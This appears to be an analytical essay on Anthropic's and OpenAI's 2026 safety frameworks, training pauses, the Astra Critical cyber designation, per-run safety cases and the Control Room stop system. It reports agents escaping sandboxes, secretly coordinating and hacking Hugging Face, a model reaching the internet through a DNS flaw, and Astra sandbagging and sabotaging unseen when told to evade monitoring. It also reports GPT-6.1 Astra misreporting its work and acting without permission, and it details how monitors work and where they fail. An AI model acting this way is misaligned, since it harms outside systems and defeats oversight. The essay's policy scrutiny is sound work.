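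### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In one, it has built or will imminently build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

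In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic must then at least match their overall risk reduction, and delay if it needs time to catch up. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

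Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak, which is when a race would be most dangerous, or when Anthropic can't tell how good the competitor's safeguards are. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Under the 2024 policy, uncertainty led to stronger protections because staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under the competitor conditions, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it can continue when it is uncertain.

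Competitors could help by publishing better evidence about their safeguards, but a single refusal can release Anthropic from its duty to match the others. Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which gives outsiders no way of knowing when it would.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic first declared the automated research threshold met in November 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen without that help. In the second case, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

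Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, multiplying effective compute by nine. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

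In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace could continue without accelerating.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to an unredacted copy, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

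METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. It was also investigating the overall pace of research at Anthropic, so the delay doesn't show how long it takes to review one report. Anthropic supplied internal data for that investigation over about 11 weeks, and METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so measurement alone can hardly show whether the true figure is above or below two.

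Other researchers have little chance of settling the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

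On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The determination came 118 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic had also acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Relying on forecasts allows it to act before an acceleration shows up in test results, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen.

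It is unclear which duties the determination triggered. The competitor conditions and compulsory outside review apply to highly capable models, but Anthropic based its determination on a trend. The day before, it had published its conclusion that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold as a company without having a single highly capable model. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

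Even if the competitor conditions applied, they probably wouldn't have required a delay. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The company plan still applies at this threshold, but it doesn't require Anthropic to complete the security research or the logging before training further.

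### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had reviewed the model before using it internally, and its staff could use it while most customers could not.

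Nothing in the policy required Anthropic to limit the model to chosen partners. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so even a serious concern about hacking would not have triggered a duty. Anthropic had to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it could choose its customers. The reporting rules refer to publicly and internally deployed models without specifying which category includes a model available only to partners.

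In the summer, Anthropic also paused some testing and training. Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations run by an outside partner, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

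These pauses were discretionary too. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop testing or training after an incident, although Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report. Both pauses addressed the danger that a model would take unauthorised actions while working with real tools. However, a safety case depends on test results, so if a developer halts evaluations but keeps using a model, the model stays in use for longer without evidence that it is safe. Anthropic continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

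In the autumn, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how well the model's goals and behaviour match its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard, not as a duty under the policy. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and reported fixing over 18,000 security issues. It had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

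Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The rule delays the use that could most directly speed up the next model, although the published policy allows that use from the first day. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, so it can start using such a model for capability research before the analysis appears.

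Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until misuse-detection classifiers improve. The policy could require such a hold if the classifiers were needed to maintain the promised protections against chemical and biological weapons. A hold to address misuse in cyberattacks would be voluntary.

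Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to start. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false statement to investors in its prospectus would carry legal risk, but the prospectus doesn't show whether the six weeks were enough. Anthropic has since given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have. They may be able to check when training starts and whether staff keep to the 14-day rule, but the policy gives them no power to stop either activity.

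## OpenAI's Astra, from possible to confirmed Critical capability

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had given up its duty to pause, but OpenAI's framework still required the company to stop developing a model that became dangerous enough. Astra, then unreleased, tested what that duty meant in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra did, and released the model on 3 September.

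### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model's capability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

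In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The consequences OpenAI feared included an attack on its own infrastructure.

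High status mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI may keep training a High model under suitable security controls. Before external deployment, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model before large-scale internal deployment. Critical status also restricts development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

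The framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards and tests only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the responses to Critical capability were "not yet specified". The halt was therefore due to end when OpenAI finished a standard it had not yet written.

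### Who decides

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research by experts and outside testers.

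Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which is in effect a safety case. It describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It tries to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours partial restrictions over a complete stop.

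The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require the board's approval in advance.

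### The competitor clause

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave similar reasons for giving up its unilateral pause. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the other company has developed or released such a system. It must then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

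The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does little to prevent one when a competitor has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have better ones. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

Competitors can also influence a decision when OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the group's recommendation. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

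### Earlier precautions at the High level

OpenAI had used precautionary treatment before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it would strengthen their safeguards and expand testing. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The system card for that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, presented the classification as a precaution.

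Astra's own biological classification is another example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the warning score on three of four tests related to the High threshold, although two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated Astra as High and acknowledged that laboratory studies might eventually change this classification.

This kind of precaution disrupts development fairly little at the High level, where OpenAI can continue training and can release the model once it has the safeguards. It is much more disruptive at the Critical level, because OpenAI would have to halt development if it applied every Critical duty as soon as it could not rule out a crossing.

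### The Hugging Face incident and the two-week pause

Before OpenAI publicly raised suspicions about Astra, it already had a reason to slow down because of other models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

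OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company believes these safeguards would have prevented the attack. At a security conference on 5 August, its staff said the agents had cooperated for months beforehand through notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Astra was not involved.

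OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to the incident. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

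OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the two-week pause. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. On 18 August, it had also cited the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The posts don't say when the pause started or ended, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came after the Astra warning. But in the days before that warning, OpenAI staff were already describing a deliberate slowdown of research to improve security, so at least part of the slowdown was not prompted by a determination about Astra.

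The distinction matters when judging the framework because an incident can lead a company to stop training even if it has no thresholds, as Anthropic's voluntary pauses that summer showed. The threshold deserves credit for a pause only if OpenAI stopped some activity because of what it had learned about Astra.

### From the warning to the release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and published the warning before it had finished investigating. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily informed the US government that it planned to delay the release.

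| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action or finding | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Paused some code execution and internet access, then some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, later with Astra as a further reason |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical capability; paused Astra activities that did not meet new controls | Test results for Astra |
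| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Both the incident and the evidence about Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and found its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | The safeguards finding |

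The clearest effect of the threshold was that OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It allowed compliant activities to continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

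By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of other jobs to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. It also continued smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather evidence before starting the largest run.

OpenAI staff could also use Astra models internally, but only after a model had passed alignment tests. The model then had to go through a period of limited deployment before becoming more widely available as a coding agent.

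The large training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had kept it on hold for three weeks after the warning, even while resuming other training. This hold is the strongest evidence in the episode that the company was willing to delay capability gains. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### What monitoring costs

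Before August, OpenAI monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, not every training run or every use of a model with tools. The new requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, and every use of Astra with tools.

Monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). If they detect something suspicious, more expensive AI systems examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.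 Even if everyone meets these targets, a dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing used to run a model, including when it attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. If a job uses 1,000 hours of processor time for inference, monitoring it would take roughly another 200. The 20% applies only to the monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing or the total cost of training. OpenAI also noted that the percentage varies considerably between kinds of work.

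This expense recurs whenever a company runs a monitored model, whereas a pause delays the company once. It gives OpenAI a reason to look for cheaper monitoring. But a company that has already paid for a monitoring system also has less reason to stop training altogether, because it can argue that the monitor makes continued work safe. That argument depends on how well the monitor works on the model being trained.

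### Why OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

OpenAI tested Astra on well-defended real software. Its experts gave the model an objective, source code and standard research tools, but under the test's rules they could not offer ideas or direct its search. In the test on a web browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. When they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours.

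In a second test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer, and built a working attack within 12 hours. The attack let a user with few permissions take full control of the machine.

The model also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. This result is less convincing because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the benchmark with 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

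The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI gave more weight to what Astra had achieved in the two expert-led tests described in the system card than to this result. It could have used the result to argue that Astra had not crossed the threshold, especially since the threshold's definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the two tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's cautious reading of the threshold was sensible because its framework treats test results as a lower bound.

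By 1 September, however, the designation had few consequences for OpenAI. The company announced it together with its finding that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so there was no publicly declared period in which Astra was Critical and its safeguards were inadequate. Astra ran for a total of at most 53 hours in the browser and operating system tests. Preparing the tests and checking the results took additional time, and OpenAI has not said when it ran the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI could have made the determination earlier, when the consequences would have been greater.

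### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to address the risk that malicious users would get help with serious attacks and the risk that Astra would carry out an attack without authorisation. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. Additional classifiers check for harmful content that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first.

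Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration attack on a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access intended for defensive security work. The safety of the release therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI chooses and supervises the people given this access, and on whether attackers can take over their accounts.

For the second risk, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models were given very difficult ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets placed in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

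These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Astra would behave the same way in other settings. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September, expanding its discussion of the tests' limits, including the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested. It also clarified how the test based on Hugging Face related to the model's training.

Monitoring had become less reliable in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI emphasised that testers had requested this behaviour and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall.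 However, the company was still relying on monitoring to justify continuing to develop Astra.

The published system card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. OpenAI had thus followed the framework's main steps for deployment, although on 1 September it was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards. In the system card two days later, it described new rounds of automated attacks it had run to validate its improvements.

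The safety work also took longer than the 25 days. OpenAI built Astra's protections on those it had developed for earlier models since February, and it had been strengthening its research environments since the July incident. A company that started this work only after a threshold warning would probably need longer.

### Did OpenAI have to halt development?

On a narrow reading, the halt clause never applied to Astra. The clause covers models that have reached the Critical threshold, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By the time it determined that Astra had reached the threshold, it had safeguards it considered sufficient. But if the clause works this way, a company can avoid a halt by continuing development while it investigates and announcing its conclusion only once its safeguards are ready.

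The framework imposes some duties earlier. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical capability, and directs staff to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI did both after 7 August. Neither provision requires a complete halt.

Other readers understood the commitment more strictly. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes Critical as the level at which a company should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework's clause uses the word "halt".

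If the halt clause applied from 7 August, OpenAI complied only if it had already specified its Critical safeguards. The controls it listed that day might count as a specification, since activities had to meet them to continue. In that case, the halt would have ended as soon as it began. But on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had spent the previous weeks defining stronger security requirements and had started to implement them. None of its August and September posts identifies a Critical standard or gives a date when the company adopted one.

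OpenAI could also argue that "development" means making the model more capable, which would allow safety work to continue. This reading makes practical sense, because some safety work is itself training. But on 7 August OpenAI paused activities that did not meet the security controls, regardless of their purpose. Safety work got priority in moving to the new systems, but other training could also continue if it met the controls.

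OpenAI therefore fell short of a literal halt, and it is unclear whether the clause required one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The planned update to the framework could have settled these questions. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way, and OpenAI promised one in a post that day. Two weeks later, the company designated Astra using the April 2025 definition. It had expected to complete the update before reaching Critical capability, but apparently had not published it.

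### Is specifying a safeguard enough?

Even a strict halt would have ended once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the earlier objection from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies here. A company can specify a monitor that detects every escape attempt, but the monitor it builds may still miss some.

The separate requirement for sufficient safeguards during development partly addresses this objection. Together, the two rules mean OpenAI must stop until it has specified the safeguards, and may then continue only if they reduce the risk enough. But the framework gives little detail on how OpenAI should establish that they do during development. It describes the Safeguards Report and the Safety Advisory Group's decision in terms of a proposed deployment, and includes no equivalent approval for resuming training.

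The difference mattered on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted the large run. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not publish a finding that they were sufficient for that run. The finding it announced four days later concerned Astra's release. Because the run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, evidence about the current model could not show that the safeguards would still be sufficient for those versions.

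One reason not to require a complete demonstration before any training resumes is that staff have to run Astra to find out whether a monitor catches its attempts to escape, and have to do some new alignment training to test whether it works. A better rule would allow small, isolated experiments during a halt and prohibit larger runs until those experiments had shown that the safeguards worked. OpenAI worked in a similar order in August, but its framework did not require it to.

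Later events showed why the evidence matters. On 18 August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that no single compromised job or service could gain unauthorised access to the internet. In September, network isolation failed when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached the live internet. The monitoring worked as intended. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

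OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test is much better evidence than a written specification, but OpenAI had designed the system after learning how that attack happened, and a new model might act differently or conceal its intentions better. OpenAI paused training again after the September escape and later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

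## OpenAI's rule that each training run needs a safety case

The Astra episode had shown that OpenAI's framework had no defined procedure for approving the restart of a training run. On 28 September 2026, the company proposed one for all its major reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case.

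OpenAI's new guidelines require a safety case for each planned training run, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold. The company therefore has nothing to gain from being slow to determine whether a model is Critical. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework allowed it to continue developing Astra while it investigated whether the model was Critical.

The word "continuing" also matters because nobody can test a model before training it. A case written at the start has to rely on earlier models, smaller runs and plans. Staff get evidence from the run itself later, and they must check whether the argument still holds as the model changes.

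OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also don't cover pre-training. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier restriction on training prescribed a check only for pre-training. OpenAI's choice makes sense if the main worry is models taking unauthorised actions, but someone could steal a powerful model's weights before reinforcement learning begins.

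### What the case covers

The technical part of a safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training should make the model less likely to attempt anything harmful. Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect if it rewards "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score through an unintended and sometimes risky shortcut. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommended cleaning up the training data with AI agents and manual checks, and adjusting the graders that score the model's work to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of test awareness that block further progress.

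Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. If they penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to act on it without writing it down, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss it.

To test containment, OpenAI wants staff to attack the sandboxes repeatedly with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They should also attack every service the model could reach. A checkpoint from the current run is the most realistic attacker available, but it could escape during the test, so OpenAI requires a safety analysis first.

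Monitoring should have high recall, catching nearly all misaligned actions even if it raises more false alarms. Urgent alerts should reach on-call staff and be able to pause the run automatically. OpenAI also recommends keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can trust them.

The safety case is strongest if these protections fail independently. A model that is slightly too willing to break rules may do no harm in a secure sandbox under a good monitor. But a more capable model may be better both at escaping the sandbox and at hiding the attempt from the monitor, so a single training run could weaken both protections.

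### Dissents, vetoes and pauses

According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run calls for dissents written as pre-mortems, in which a critic assumes that the run has gone badly wrong and explains how it could have happened. The training team can then answer with evidence or change its plans while changes are still easy to make. A written dissent also makes it harder for a leader who approved the run to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem.

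The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must approve the safety case, and thezvi treats each of them as having a veto. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets the chief executive decide alone. But all three are senior managers of a company that wants the run to succeed. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management.

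The guidelines also provide for pausing a run and rolling the model back to an earlier version. An automatic pause is most useful when nobody answers an alert. It is harder to decide what to do when new evidence contradicts the approved safety case, because someone must judge whether the remaining argument is good enough.

That judgement depends partly on what counts as an incident. thezvi wants OpenAI to count any attempt at misaligned action, even one that a safeguard prevents or that the model abandons for strategic reasons. This would be a sensible addition, because an escape attempt casts doubt on the claim that alignment training had made such attempts unlikely, even if the sandbox holds and there is no harm outside it.

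### The September pause

OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models when it published the guidelines. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in the September escape described earlier, the monitor worked, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, causing confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

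If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, the run continued for about two hours longer than allowed. OpenAI had a written rule and a working monitor, but no reliable way to carry out the decision.

The company then paused some training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. The pause did not cover less capable models or work without tools. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would continue training only after it had made its internal testing secure enough to contain the models and set up live monitoring, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

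Training resumed three days later, on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Three days is very little time for such work, but OpenAI had been strengthening its research systems since the Hugging Face incident in July and may have nearly finished.

Taking the models offline simplified the containment argument. The developer of an offline model has to show that the model has no route to the internet, which is easier to state and test than the claim that every route permitted by a filter is safe. The drawback is that an offline model can't practise on live websites.

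OpenAI published its evidence for the new containment on 23 October, after the restart. *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments that the company had attacked with its strongest models. It grouped the findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI may have had some of these results before 1 October, but outsiders could not use them to judge the restart at the time. The Insider also did not report whether the three leaders had approved safety cases for the resumed runs, which would have been an early test of the guidelines.

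OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Anthropic had cited this kind of uncertainty when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's choice shows that a company can accept a short pause despite such uncertainty, at least after an embarrassing failure.

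### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The news that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra came out on the same day as the guidelines. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

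OpenAI therefore withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, not because its abilities had crossed another threshold. The company told the Journal that the model was not part of the September pause. OpenAI had cancelled the model's release but still hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model to produce later versions of GPT-6.

Under the guidelines, each of those runs should have its own documentation. A model built on the same base had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Those faults could carry over into the next model even if the developer withheld the first from customers, so a convincing safety case would have to identify their cause and show what the team had changed.

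Jain said that OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, in remarks quoted by RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). The cancellation is evidence of that, but it was a smaller sacrifice than it may appear, because an agent that misreports its work and ignores limits is a poor product and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Altman also presented the decision as part of the normal course of business.

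Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. This objection would apply even if OpenAI always decided well, because the public has no assurance that the next decision will be a good one.

### Control Room and the staged reviews

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that authorises and stops research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research workload involving agentic inference, in which a model acts over a series of steps, must link to an approved safety case. OpenAI had this requirement in place six weeks after writing that documentation "should be required". It covers evaluations and other agentic research jobs as well as frontier training runs.

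When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If staff or a monitor has ordered a stop, the check fails and the model produces nothing more for that job.

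The job's code may keep running, but it can do little without a model. OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers write many kinds of job and change them often, while far fewer pieces of software run the models. A stop therefore works even if a researcher hasn't built a working off switch, and it applies to all the models a job uses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines briefly store recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider, this setting already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

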